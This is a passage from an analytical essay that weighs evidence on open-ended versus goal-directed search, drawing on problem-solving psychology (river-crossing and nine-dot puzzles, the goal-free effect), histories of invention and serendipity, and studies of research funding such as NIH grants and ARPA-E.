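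The agents also bred a skull, so Earle and colleagues repeated the test of varying its weights. Most changes left something skull-like, whereas changes to the network trained by gradient descent had distorted the image, but no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The comparison can't isolate the effect of searching without a target, because the agents' skull was cruder than the original and NEAT grew its network while gradient descent trained one with a fixed structure. It does suggest that a search with a broad goal, such as breeding familiar objects, can produce a fairly orderly network.

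## People solving problems with and without a stated goal

Picbreeder's users chose their own aims, so nobody knows how the same people would have done with a fixed target. Psychologists have tested the effect of a target more directly by giving people small puzzles and varying how precisely they state the goal. They have also studied how people with a goal search for a solution, and where those people get stuck.

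### Means-ends analysis

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human thought by simulating it on computers, described a method that they believed people use in all areas of life. They called it means-ends analysis. As Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, explains it, the solver repeats these steps:

1. Compare the current situation with the goal and find the most important difference.
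2. Look for an action that would reduce that difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it and return to step 1.
4. If something blocks the action, make removing the obstacle a subgoal and apply the same method to that.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose two disks sit on the left peg and have to end up on the right peg. The most important difference between this position and the goal is that the large disk is on the wrong peg, but it cannot move while the small disk is on top of it. The solver sets the subgoal of clearing the small disk away and puts it on the middle peg, because the large disk needs the right one. The large disk then goes to the right peg and the small disk follows.

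Hill climbing would put the small disk on the right peg straight away, because that looks most like the goal, and the small disk would then block the large one. Means-ends analysis avoids this mistake because a subgoal can justify a step that brings no visible progress. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school phones a repair shop because the car needs a new battery. The call doesn't bring the child closer to school, but the parent knows enough about cars to see why it helps.

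People find it difficult to take steps that temporarily make the situation less like the goal, and Anderson notes that they are very reluctant to do so. He also argues that relying on similarity to the goal is usually sensible, since most problems can be solved that way.

### Crossing the river

In the river-crossing puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs must get from the left bank to the right. Their boat holds two and needs at least one rower. If orcs outnumber hobbits on either bank, they kill them, though a bank with no hobbits is safe. One of the shortest solutions takes these 11 crossings, with H for a hobbit and O for an orc:

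| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards | Number across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OO to the right | HHHO | OO | 2 |
| 2 | O back | HHHOO | O | 1 |
| 3 | OO to the right | HHH | OOO | 3 |
| 4 | O back | HHHO | OO | 2 |
| 5 | HH to the right | HO | HHOO | 4 |
| 6 | HO back | HHOO | HO | 2 |
| 7 | HH to the right | OO | HHHO | 4 |
| 8 | O back | OOO | HHH | 3 |
| 9 | OO to the right | O | HHHOO | 5 |
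| 10 | O back | OO | HHHO | 4 |
| 11 | OO to the right | – | HHHOOO | 6 |

Somebody has to row the boat back each time, so solvers soon accept that every return trip takes one traveller off the right bank. After the fifth crossing, though, sending back any single traveller breaks the rule, and the only two legal moves each send back two. Sending back the two hobbits who have just arrived undoes the previous crossing. The correct move is to send back a hobbit and an orc. Both moves leave two travellers on the right bank, so solvers can't choose between them by counting how many are across.

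Anderson explains that some puzzles lack the kind of prerequisites that would suggest subgoals, so people's moves in them look like hill climbing.

In *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, Knowles and Delaney (2005) gave the puzzle to 70 students, and 64 solved it within 20 minutes. As in studies from the 1970s, students working under the ordinary rules had the most trouble after crossings 2 and 5, returning to those positions more often than to others and making more illegal moves there. After crossing 2, the correct move sends two orcs to join a third, which can look like a dead end to someone who hasn't planned the return trip.

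In a second experiment, 81 students solved the puzzle twice. On the first attempt, one group had to rate ten words for pleasantness whenever they let the orcs outnumber the hobbits. Over the two attempts, this group averaged 2.35 illegal moves and the other group 6.48. The penalty did not significantly change the number of legal moves, so it seems to have made students more careful without helping them find the route.

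A larger version has five travellers of each kind and a boat for three, and it also takes at least 11 crossings. In *A production system model for human problem solving*, Schmalhofer and Polson (1986) gave it to 120 students, who averaged about 28 legal moves and 4 to 7 illegal ones, depending on their group. Two of the three groups had an on-screen list of possible moves and their results, but did no better than the third. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that these students had ignored the list.

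The goal alone may not explain all this wandering. *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977) accounted for people's moves in four versions of the puzzle with a model that combined means-ends analysis, memory and a check for illegal moves. But Schmalhofer and Polson report that this model could not explain behaviour in the larger puzzle without awkward additions. They proposed that people switch between getting as many travellers across as possible and keeping the two kinds balanced on each bank, which is an easy way to obey the rule.

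In the larger puzzle, balancing leads to a dead end. Reed, a psychologist who worked on the puzzle with Simon in the 1970s, describes an experiment in which some people were given the subgoal of getting three cannibals (the orcs of this version) alone on the far side, with the boat back on the near side. They needed 20 moves on average, compared with 30 for people without the hint. In a simulation that reproduced these results, the hint made the simulated solvers switch from balancing to means-ends analysis. So here people got stuck because they were balancing, and pursuing the goal more directly helped them. A similar hint made no difference in the smaller puzzle.

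The puzzle is therefore only weak evidence of deception. It requires a step back that people find difficult, but most still finish within 20 minutes. By contrast, fitness-based search rarely solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

### Nine dots and enough progress

In a harder puzzle, people try to draw four connected straight lines through nine dots arranged in a three-by-three square. Fewer than 5 percent succeed. The lines have to run past the edge of the square and turn where there is no dot.

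MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed in 2001 that people working on the nine-dot problem choose lines that cancel as many dots as possible and check whether each line makes enough progress. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Modelling insight*, define enough as the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. At the start, that is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 dots per line. A line along the top row cancels three, which is more than enough. Six dots and three lines are left, so the next line needs to cancel two, and a line down the right side does. Four dots and two lines are then left, so two is enough again, and a line along the bottom cancels two more. All three lines have made enough progress, but no single line from the bottom left corner can cancel both of the remaining dots.

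MacGregor and his co-workers found that people did better when given a first line that stayed inside the square than when given one that extended outside it. This counts against the rival explanation that people wrongly assume the lines must stay inside the square, which predicts that the outside line should help. On their account, progress falls short sooner with the inside line, which prompts people to look for a different kind of move. *When insight just won't come* (Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor, 2001) also reports that visual hints failed in three further experiments.

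Ormerod and colleagues implemented the progress account as a program. Like people, it solved the puzzle in fewer than 5 percent of runs, and it did better with an inside first line than an outside one. But they had to write the initial description of the puzzle into the program by hand, so the match is weaker evidence about how people first come to see the puzzle.

The measure of progress misleads people here, but falling short of it also prompts them to try something new. Lehman and Stanley's fitness-based program did not react this way when it got stuck. Someone who ignored progress altogether would avoid being misled, but would also miss the sign that they needed a new approach.

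### Taking the goal away

School problems usually ask for one particular answer, such as the size of an angle *x*. The educational psychologist John Sweller studied problems that instead ask students to find all the angles they can. Students often learn more from these problems, a result known as the goal-free effect. Nhouyvanisvong and Koedinger, reviewing the research in *Goal Specificity and Learning*, report that less specific goals help people learn a subject's rules and principles, but that specific goals can help too.

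Sweller's explanation is that working towards a specific goal puts a greater load on memory. Suppose angle *x* depends on angle *y*, which depends on angle *z*, which the student can calculate immediately. A student looking for *x* works backwards and has to remember that *x* and *y* are still unsolved while searching for *z*. A student told to find every angle calculates *z*, notices that *y* is now possible, and then finds *x*. This takes less effort, leaving more attention for learning the rules of geometry. In experiments on the Tower of Hanoi, Anderson and a colleague found that people take longer over moves that require more subgoals, which fits the idea that subgoals take mental effort.

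Sweller and Marvin Levine used mazes in 1982 to study the effect of telling people where the goal is. *Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001) describes a later maze experiment with 40 young and 40 old adults, who were told the finish either as a specific location or in more general terms. Young adults did better in every condition, but the gap was much smaller when the goal was general. The researchers took this as support for the memory explanation, because working memory tends to decline with age. But the gap may also have shrunk because the young adults had little room left to improve, so the result is suggestive at most.

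Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak offered a different explanation in 1996. They argued that people learning how a system works have to search among possible rules as well as possible actions. A specific target draws their attention to the actions that reach it, while a vague one leaves them free to test rules.

*Goal specificity effects on hypothesis testing in problem solving* reports a test of this idea. Participants learned to control a system with three inputs and three outputs while thinking aloud. Those without a specific goal concentrated on testing hypotheses, while those with one concentrated on the target, though this difference appeared only after a while. Participants without a specific goal again had the usual advantage. Giving participants a hypothesis to test also improved performance. Rule testing explains this more easily than memory load does, because a hypothesis is one more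 thing to keep in mind. The two explanations are compatible, however, because testing rules also takes memory that a specific goal might use up.

### Learning how a problem works and solving it now

The goal-free effect mainly concerns learning, whereas novelty search is meant to produce a solution. A person can finish a task without learning much about it. When students in Knowles and Delaney's study solved the river-crossing puzzle a second time, they made fewer illegal moves but not significantly fewer legal ones, so they had learned little about the route from their first success.

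People can also learn more without giving up the goal. Reed describes an experiment on the larger puzzle in which some people knew they would have to solve it twice. They did better on the second attempt than people who hadn't been told, and they remembered useful subgoals better than individual moves. Both groups were trying to get everyone across the river, but the people who expected a second attempt also had a reason to study how to do it.

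*When the goal gets in the way* (2009) describes an experiment with balance scales in which some participants without a specific goal worked out the rule that governed the scale. Among people who never found the rule, those with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. Misleading examples also left people without a specific goal fixated on wrong hypotheses, but didn't have this effect on people with one. Exploring therefore seems to have been a risk that helped only those who found the rule. The comparison leaves out these successful explorers, who may have been the ablest members of their group, so it may overstate the benefit of a specific goal. But people with a specific goal also did better on a later test of difficult problems, so their advantage wasn't confined to the original task.

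### When there is too much to explore

All these tasks take an hour at most, and the smaller river-crossing puzzle has only 15 legal positions. The goal-free effect may depend on having few possibilities. In 2017, Sweller told Ollie Lovell, who has written a book on Sweller's theory, that goal-free problems work very well, but only in a few areas. In a physics exercise, a student told to calculate everything might have three to five quantities to find, and soon calculates the one needed to answer the original question. Someone told to rearrange an algebraic equation in as many ways as possible could go on forever. Sweller said his group had never tried goal-free problems with that sort of material, so this limit is his judgement.

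Simple arithmetic supports him. If a problem has five quantities, a student who calculates all five is certain to find the right one. If each step offers three choices and the answer lies six steps away along a single path, there are 3⁶, or 729, paths to try. Exploring them all takes far more work than a geometry exercise does, and the student learns nothing about the answer from most of it.

*Costs and benefits of more learner freedom* presents meta-analyses of a broader group of training methods, which have learners discover relationships for themselves, often in larger problems than a diagram with a few unknown angles. According to the paper, earlier evidence was mixed on how well exploratory learning transfers to new tasks.

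Teachers meet the same limit. In *The Goal-Free Effect*, a book extract published by textsavvy, Greg Ashman describes a problem about the depth of water in a tidal harbour. Students who explored it freely did not find the features he had intended. He concludes that a goal-free problem must be open enough for students to explore with what they already know, yet constrained enough that they will probably reach the unstated goal. Teachers can choose such a problem because they already know the answer, whereas researchers working on an open question do not.

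## Accident and intention in the history of invention

Stanley and Lehman's historical examples concern inventors, who have no teacher to choose suitable problems for them. The examples include the vacuum tube, the Wright brothers' engine and the microwave oven. The microwave oven grew out of the magnetron, a tube that powered radar sets, after the radar engineer Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

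### Tubes, relays and engines

The dates support the account of the vacuum tube as a stepping stone to the computer. Trinity College Dublin's timeline of early computing puts the vacuum tube in 1904 and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry's electronic adder in 1939. Scientific American credits the radio industry's tubes with opening the way to digital circuits.

Computers could also be built without tubes. According to *A Brief History of Electrical Technology*, the German inventor Konrad Zuse worked alone and had no supply of tubes, so he built his programmable Z3 from relays, which are electromechanical switches. Tubes made computers faster. *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017) describes how two wartime tube machines, Britain's Colossus and America's ENIAC, were faster than every other computer. Until ENIAC became public, most engineers had been sceptical of any plan to compute with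 tubes.

That scepticism suggests that relevance filters can exclude useful components. Many leading engineers asked in 1940 what to build a computer from would probably have ruled out the tube, which had been around for more than 30 years. But John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, who used tubes despite such doubts, had a definite goal. Foster (2021) explains in *The Computer Age Turns 75* that they proposed ENIAC mainly to calculate the paths of shells and bombs, because the job was taking more and more people to do by hand.

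The Wright brothers' engine also combined old and new. Petrol engines already existed, but no manufacturer would supply one that was light and powerful enough, so the brothers' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one.

### Four kinds of happy accident

"Serendipity" covers several relationships between what people were looking for and what they found. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorts them by whether the researchers had a target and what problem their discovery solved.

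| Type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators looking into a mustard gas explosion in 1943 found that the soldiers' white blood cell counts had dropped, which led to chemotherapy |
| Mertonian | Yes | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
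| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for car windows |

Yaqub drew 118 examples from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton and found hundreds more elsewhere. The stories only had to be plausible, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common each type is. The type can also depend on where the story starts. Goodyear's accident looks Bushian if we consider only the moment at the stove, but Mertonian if we include the ten years before it.

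Penicillin is similarly hard to place, and Yaqub discusses it without giving it a type. In the 1920s Alexander Fleming was playing with ways of growing bacteria when a drop from his runny nose destroyed some of the colonies. This led him to lysozyme, a natural antibacterial substance, and made him alert to the mould that later contaminated one of his dishes. The discovery is probably Bushian, because doctors already needed a treatment for infections but Fleming wasn't looking for one in that dish. It looks more Mertonian if the story starts with lysozyme.

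The later work on penicillin was directed. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, with help from the drug companies Merck and Pfizer, set out to turn the mould into a mass-produced medicine. They also had some luck when a laboratory aide, Mary Hunt, brought in a rotten cantaloupe whose mould was 3,000 times as potent as Fleming's. That accident was Mertonian, since it helped solve the problem they were already working on.

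Viagra is a more recent case, which Yaqub classes as Walpolian. In the 1990s, Pfizer was testing the drug for angina, a heart condition. It didn't work well, but the trials showed that it could treat erectile dysfunction, so Pfizer developed it for that instead.

Walpolian discoveries fit the wording of the strong claim because nobody was aiming at them, but they give little support to working without a target. Pfizer ran those trials because it wanted an angina drug, and without that goal there would have been no surprising result. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for untargeted research or weaken the case for targeted research.

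### The bomb, the Moon and ammonia

Some very ambitious projects achieved their goals. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and synthetic ammonia are among the clearest examples, and all three projects began with important stepping stones already in place.

| Goal | Already available | Developed for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project, from 1942) | Nuclear fission, Teflon | Industrial uranium enrichment, plutonium production, a way to compress a plutonium core |
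| Moon landing (Kennedy's target, 1961) | Large rockets, satellites, the first human spaceflights | The Saturn V rocket, a lunar lander, docking in space |
| Ammonia from the nitrogen in air (William Crookes's appeal, 1898) | Theory of chemical equilibrium, liquefied air as a source of nitrogen | High-pressure reactors, a cheap and durable catalyst |

Yaqub describes how two of the atomic bomb's stepping stones came about. The researchers who discovered fission were testing whether irradiated uranium produces radium. Roy Plunkett discovered Teflon while looking for a non-toxic refrigerant, and at first it seemed too expensive to be useful. The bomb's developers later needed gaskets that could resist the corrosive gas used in uranium enrichment, and Teflon could. Nobody planning a bomb in 1935 would have funded research on refrigerants, but once Teflon existed, the developers could recognise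 its use because they knew precisely what they needed.

The history of rocketry is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard worked on rockets early in the twentieth century partly because they wanted people to travel into space, long before anyone could have written a realistic plan. Armies later paid for large rockets as weapons. The stepping stones to the Moon landing therefore came both from people who were aiming at space and from people with other aims.

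Directed search mattered even more in the development of ammonia synthesis. Fritz Haber demonstrated a workable process in 1909, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory in 1913 after its chemists had tested thousands of possible catalysts. They compared catalysts largely by how long each lasted and how much ammonia it produced, and this objective seems to have guided them well.

These cases show that people can reach ambitious goals deliberately, but not how often such attempts succeed, because famous successes are as selective a sample as famous accidents.

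### Tracing innovations backwards

In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups tried to replace anecdotes with counts. They picked finished innovations and traced the research behind them.

*Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the US Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists looked for science and technology that each system used but its predecessor had not. They identified 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. Of these, 61 percent were aimed at the requirements of a specific system, and more than 85 percent of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

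The project's time limit favoured directed work. The teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War and stopped collecting data in 1967. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the undirected research that mattered would therefore have been too old to count, and newer work may not yet have found a use.

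Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported strong criticism of Project Hindsight from scientists at the time. The project's final report does defend basic research, pointing out that people who wanted a better amplifier but knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) suggests that the political controversy may have changed the content of the project's later reports.

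The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned TRACES, a 1969 study by the Illinois Institute of Technology. It was one of several studies that followed Hindsight and traced particular advances in science and medicine. The physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps objected that the researchers behind these later studies had chosen their own cases. For *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), they instead asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. They then worked backwards from each of the top ten, asking what people had to learn before the next step was possible.

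Open heart surgery came first on almost every list, and Comroe and Dripps traced it to 25 bodies of knowledge. The surgery required a machine to pump blood and add oxygen to it while the surgeon worked on the heart. John Gibbon, a surgeon, spent about two decades developing one for this purpose. The machine would have failed if the blood had clotted, so it also required heparin, which prevents clotting. Pure heparin became available in 1934, the year Gibbon began, and had come from basic research on how blood clots.

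Across all ten advances, Comroe and Dripps identified about 3,000 necessary reports and planned to examine the 500 most important. *From bedside to bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2010) summarises their 1976 results, in which 41 percent of the key articles had no clinical aim when the work was done and 62 percent were basic research.

Advocates of basic research often quote the 62 percent figure, but the 41 percent figure is more relevant to whether researchers were aiming at the result. It means that 59 percent of the articles did have a clinical aim. At least 21 percent must have been basic research with a clinical aim, because the 41 percent without one can't account for all 62. So even this study, which many people cite in favour of undirected research, found that most of the key work had a medical purpose. A clinical aim is broader than aiming at open heart surgery, so some of those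 researchers may still have been surprised by where their work led.

The figures are also doubtful. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) describes objections that Richard Smith of the *British Medical Journal* raised in 1987. Smith pointed out that the list of advances left out the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease, which was arguably more useful to doctors than anything on it. Greek and Greek aren't neutral, since they oppose using sentient animals in basic research, but Grant and his co-workers were also critical and concluded that the study was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003), written when these findings first came out, reports that it was unclear whose opinions Comroe and Dripps had surveyed and how they had defined a key article.

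Grant and colleagues then used publication databases to trace five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. Only 2 to 21 percent of the underlying research was basic, and it took about 17 years to lead to an advance. They warned against reading too much into these numbers because their method had serious limitations. The gap between 62 percent and 2 to 21 percent probably reflects differences in the field, the definition of "basic" and how far back each group looked, so no single percentage from these studies is a good estimate of the share of basic research behind discoveries in general.

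### Asking the inventors

According to ScienceAlert, half of all patented inventions "arise unexpectedly". The figure comes from Pagan Kennedy's book *Inventology*, which cites a 2005 survey of patent holders.

This is probably the PatVal survey of European inventors, on which Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani (2005) wrote the final report. It is much larger than the collections of famous accidents. Giuri and Mariani (2007), in *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, analyse answers about 9,017 patents, most of which are not famous. According to a presentation by Gambardella, the researchers sent about 27,000 questionnaires in 2003 and 2004 about patents first filed between 1993 and 1997, so inventors were recalling their intentions from at least six years earlier.

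Even if the figure of one half is right, an "unexpected" invention could be a by-product of a project with a different target, an idea that came to someone outside any project, or a planned result reached by a surprising route. Only the first two would support the strong claim, and the by-product would still depend on a project with a target. The survey also started from patents, so it missed projects that produced nothing, and few patents are ambitious discoveries in Stanley and Lehman's sense.

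### How much unrelated work was there?

All these counts start from successes. Suppose that 60 percent of breakthroughs towards some goal draw on unrelated work. Whether that is a good reason to stop aiming at the goal depends on how much unrelated work people do.

If 95 percent of all work is unrelated to the goal, then out of 10,000 projects, 9,500 are unrelated and 500 are related. Suppose they lead to 100 breakthroughs, and credit each breakthrough to one kind of work:

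- Unrelated work leads to 60 breakthroughs from 9,500 projects, or about 0.6 per 100 projects.
- Related work leads to 40 breakthroughs from 500 projects, or 8 per 100 projects.

Related work therefore produces about 13 times as many breakthroughs per project as unrelated work, even though it accounts for a minority of the total. Unrelated work would have to account for more than 95 percent of breakthroughs to have the higher rate per project.

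Project Hindsight's researchers estimated that the military departments spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $7 billion. The military departments had paid for about 85 percent of the new knowledge used in the weapons studied. By this measure, each dollar they spent was roughly four times as productive as a dollar spent by the others. This is unsurprising because the study counted only contributions to weapons, so a dollar that helped produce a vaccine would count as wasted.

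The invented example has the same limitation. The 9,500 unrelated projects may have produced hundreds of breakthroughs towards other goals, so a funder who wants as many discoveries as possible might prefer them, though one who wants a particular cure probably shouldn't. Neither funder can use the average to decide where to spend the next dollar. Gibbon's machine needed both heparin and years of directed engineering, so funding only one of them would not have produced open heart surgery.

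Histories of invention can therefore show that unrelated stepping stones occur and that some were essential, but not that working without an objective is the better policy. Judging that would also require knowing about the failures and what the same people would have achieved with an objective.

Studies that follow research forwards at least include the failures. Greek and Greek describe a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues that began with 101 basic research papers from 1979 to 1983 whose findings looked highly promising for medicine. By 2003, 27 had led to randomised trials and five to a licensed treatment. Five in 101 is a low rate, but directed work often fails too. Greek and Greek also cite an estimate that a new drug entering its first human trials has about an 8 percent chance of reaching the market. The two rates aren't comparable, because a drug at that stage has already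 survived years of selection, while a laboratory finding is near the start. A fair test would compare similar researchers with similar budgets from the beginning and require only some to pursue a fixed goal.

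## Research funding: directed projects compared with free exploration

Research funders come close to running an experiment on directed projects and free exploration when they fund similar scientists on different terms. Some fund a project with stated aims, while others fund a scientist and let them choose the problem. Economists have compared these arrangements using citations, patents and business results, and their data usually include grants that produced no useful results.

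### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for renewable terms of several years and lets them decide what to work on. Most of their colleagues depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, where applicants describe a project in advance and need results to get their funding renewed. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this difference to study what makes scientists explore.

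The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already doing very well, so the study compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It used propensity-score weighting to give the most weight to award winners whose records made them look like plausible Howard Hughes appointees. It then compared how much each group's output changed over time. For example, if the investigators went from two highly cited papers each to four, while the weighted comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be one extra paper each. The comparison group's rise shows what would probably have happened without the appointment.

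After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also had more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before. If the institute had only chosen scientists who were about to succeed anyway, we would expect fewer flops, so the combination suggests that its investigators took bigger risks. But they also published more papers overall, and people who write more papers usually write more bad ones, even without taking extra risks.

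Besides freedom to choose their topics, Howard Hughes investigators had longer funding, more money, a more forgiving first review and a prestigious title that may have attracted good students. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Azoulay emphasised time and security, telling MIT News: "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." Such protection would also help someone who spends two decades on one fixed goal, as John Gibbon did with the heart-lung machine.

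### What happens to ordinary grants

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, asked how often NIH grants contribute to patents. Unlike the studies that traced inventions backwards, theirs started with 365,380 grants from 1980 to 2007, so it also counted grants that contributed to no patents.

About 8.4 percent of the grants led directly to a patent that acknowledged the grant, usually one belonging to a university or hospital, while 31 percent produced research that a private company's patent later cited. For patents on marketed drugs, the figures were below 1 percent and about 5 percent. Most of the practical benefit measurable through patents therefore came from other people using the results.

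Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants. Since nobody agrees on where the line falls, they drew it in several ways:

- Private patents cited research from 35 percent of grants aimed at a disease and 30 percent of the others.
- Grants for research on patients and grants for other research had almost identical rates.
- Among grants that weren't aimed at a disease, those for work on simple organisms did almost as well as those for work on animals closer to humans.
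- Grants that answered a targeted NIH call did about as well as grants for projects that scientists had proposed themselves, though slightly more of the former contributed to approved drugs.

These differences are small beside those between medical fields. A later study, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019), found that about 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from more than 60 percent of grants by the infectious diseases institute, but only 20 percent of those by the mental health institute. The paper cautions that the gap partly reflects how hard it is to invent treatments in each field.

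The similar rates for basic and applied grants count against the idea that research must have a practical aim to be useful, but they don't support the idea that basic research is much more useful either. Basic research can still have a precise aim, such as finding out how yeast cells divide, even if the application never mentions a disease. The comparison of targeted calls with scientists' own proposals comes closer to testing directed research against free exploration, but both groups had to say what they planned to do, and the difference was who had picked the topic.

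Citations in patents are also an imperfect measure. Applicants cite papers to satisfy legal requirements, so a citation doesn't prove that the research influenced them. Li and colleagues counted only direct citations, so a grant gets no credit if its paper inspired a second paper and the patent cited only the second. This probably understates the contribution of basic research more than that of applied research, because basic research tends to be further from any product.

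### Benefits in another disease area

Counting grants and patents can't show what extra funding achieves, because the NIH may give more to fields that are about to produce inventions anyway. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using a quirk in how the NIH allocates funding.

A committee of specialists in one area of science scores applications on many diseases and ranks them against one another. Each disease institute then funds the applications on its own disease in order of rank until its budget runs out. Suppose two committees give the same score to two cancer applications, but the first application ranks in the top 10 percent because its committee had a weak batch that year, while the second ranks only in the top 20 percent because its batch was strong. If the cancer institute has enough money for the first but not the second, only the first committee's field gets a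 grant, despite the equal scores.

The researchers looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off and assumed that, on average, half of a field's applications in that range would win. A field with four such applications and three winners therefore received one more grant than expected, a windfall worth about $1.6 million on average. By comparing fields with larger and smaller windfalls, and adjusting for scores and ranks, they estimated that an extra $10 million leads to 2.7 more private patents, or about one patent for every two or three grants. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 5.3. Estimates that didn't rely on windfalls were between 3.2 and 3.7 and were more precise, but they are easier to dispute because promising fields may attract both money and patents.

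To see which disease areas benefited, the researchers assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest share of the NIH research it cited. An extra $10 million for one disease area produced about 1.4 more patents in that area and 2.2 in others. These figures were estimated separately and add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so they aren't exact shares. Without the windfall method, the estimates were 2.7 patents in the funded area and 2.3 in others. With either method, roughly half of the additional patents were outside the funded area.

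A cancer institute that judged its grants only by their contribution to cancer treatment would therefore miss about half of what they achieved. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that judging research by its relevance to a goal can undervalue it, because it comes from many ordinary grants instead of a few famous accidents. But the evidence concerns the funder's goal more than the scientist's. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, a cancer institute funds a study of cell division in frog embryos, which may also help research on tissue regeneration. The scientist set out to understand cell division and succeeded. Also, three of the institutes in the sample don't focus on a particular disease, so some of their grants may count as benefiting "another area" even though they had no disease area to begin with.

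Among the 8,704 funded grants near the cut-off in the same data, those with better ranks did not produce significantly more papers or patents. Li and Agha found in 2015 that scores did predict results across the whole range of funded grants, so reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but not rank those that are nearly tied. This is a good argument for a lottery among applications close to the cut-off, though not among all applicants. Such a lottery would probably reduce expected results only slightly, and it might let through some proposals whose value reviewers can't yet see.

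### Paying scientists to change direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that moving scientists into new areas is expensive, which suggests that free choice does not encourage exploration by itself. Myers studied NIH requests for applications, in which the agency sets aside money for a topic and invites scientists to compete for it. Scientists were far more likely to apply if the topic was close to their previous work, and the size of the budget mattered much less. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

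Myers also estimated that scientists would need about a fourfold increase in expected funding to make up for moving one standard deviation further from their past work. A shift of that size can be so small that an outsider might not notice it. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

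Scientists who choose their own topics mostly choose something close to their last one. They have sensible reasons to do so, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and expertise takes years to build. But a funder that relies entirely on their proposals may leave large areas unstudied.

NIH staff told Myers that they issue targeted calls partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of NIH's mental health institute, said that such calls can open up neglected fields and support risky work that might do badly in ordinary peer review. Each project has a specific objective, but the agency uses the calls to add variety to its portfolio as a whole. This resembles novelty search, since the agency looks at what its scientists are already doing, finds an empty area and rewards people for working there.

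Other calls respond to members of Congress, who ask the NIH to study particular diseases, often after lobbying. The agency still tends to broaden these requests. When Congress asked for work on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for measures against a range of dangerous microbes.

Myers reports that more productive scientists seem to pursue targeted grants, which could more than make up for the extra cost of getting people to switch topics. If they do, the results of these grants partly reflect who applied, and a high success rate wouldn't prove that setting the topic had helped.

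### ARPA-E

The US Department of Energy's (DOE) Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a more ambitious attempt at directed research. It copies DARPA, the military agency that funds high-risk technology. Its managers serve limited terms and actively supervise the projects in their programmes. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects.

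*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compares them with rejected applicants, startups funded by a related government programme, and other clean technology startups. The ARPA-E group patented more than all three, at about twice the rate of similar firms. Its business outcomes were better than those of the rejected applicants, but not those of the other two groups. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the problem of the "valley of death", the period when a technology works but its inventors can't raise enough money to bring it to market.

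Later evaluations cover more projects. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found signs of progress in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) but considered it too early to expect the agency to have met its goals. They have since carried out a second evaluation at the request of Congress. Grist reports that, according to this evaluation, about $4 billion of ARPA-E spending led to more than 1,400 patents and over $20 billion in further funding. Funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to obtain patents and investment. For about 40 percent of grants, other companies tried to copy the technology once a startup had shown that it worked.

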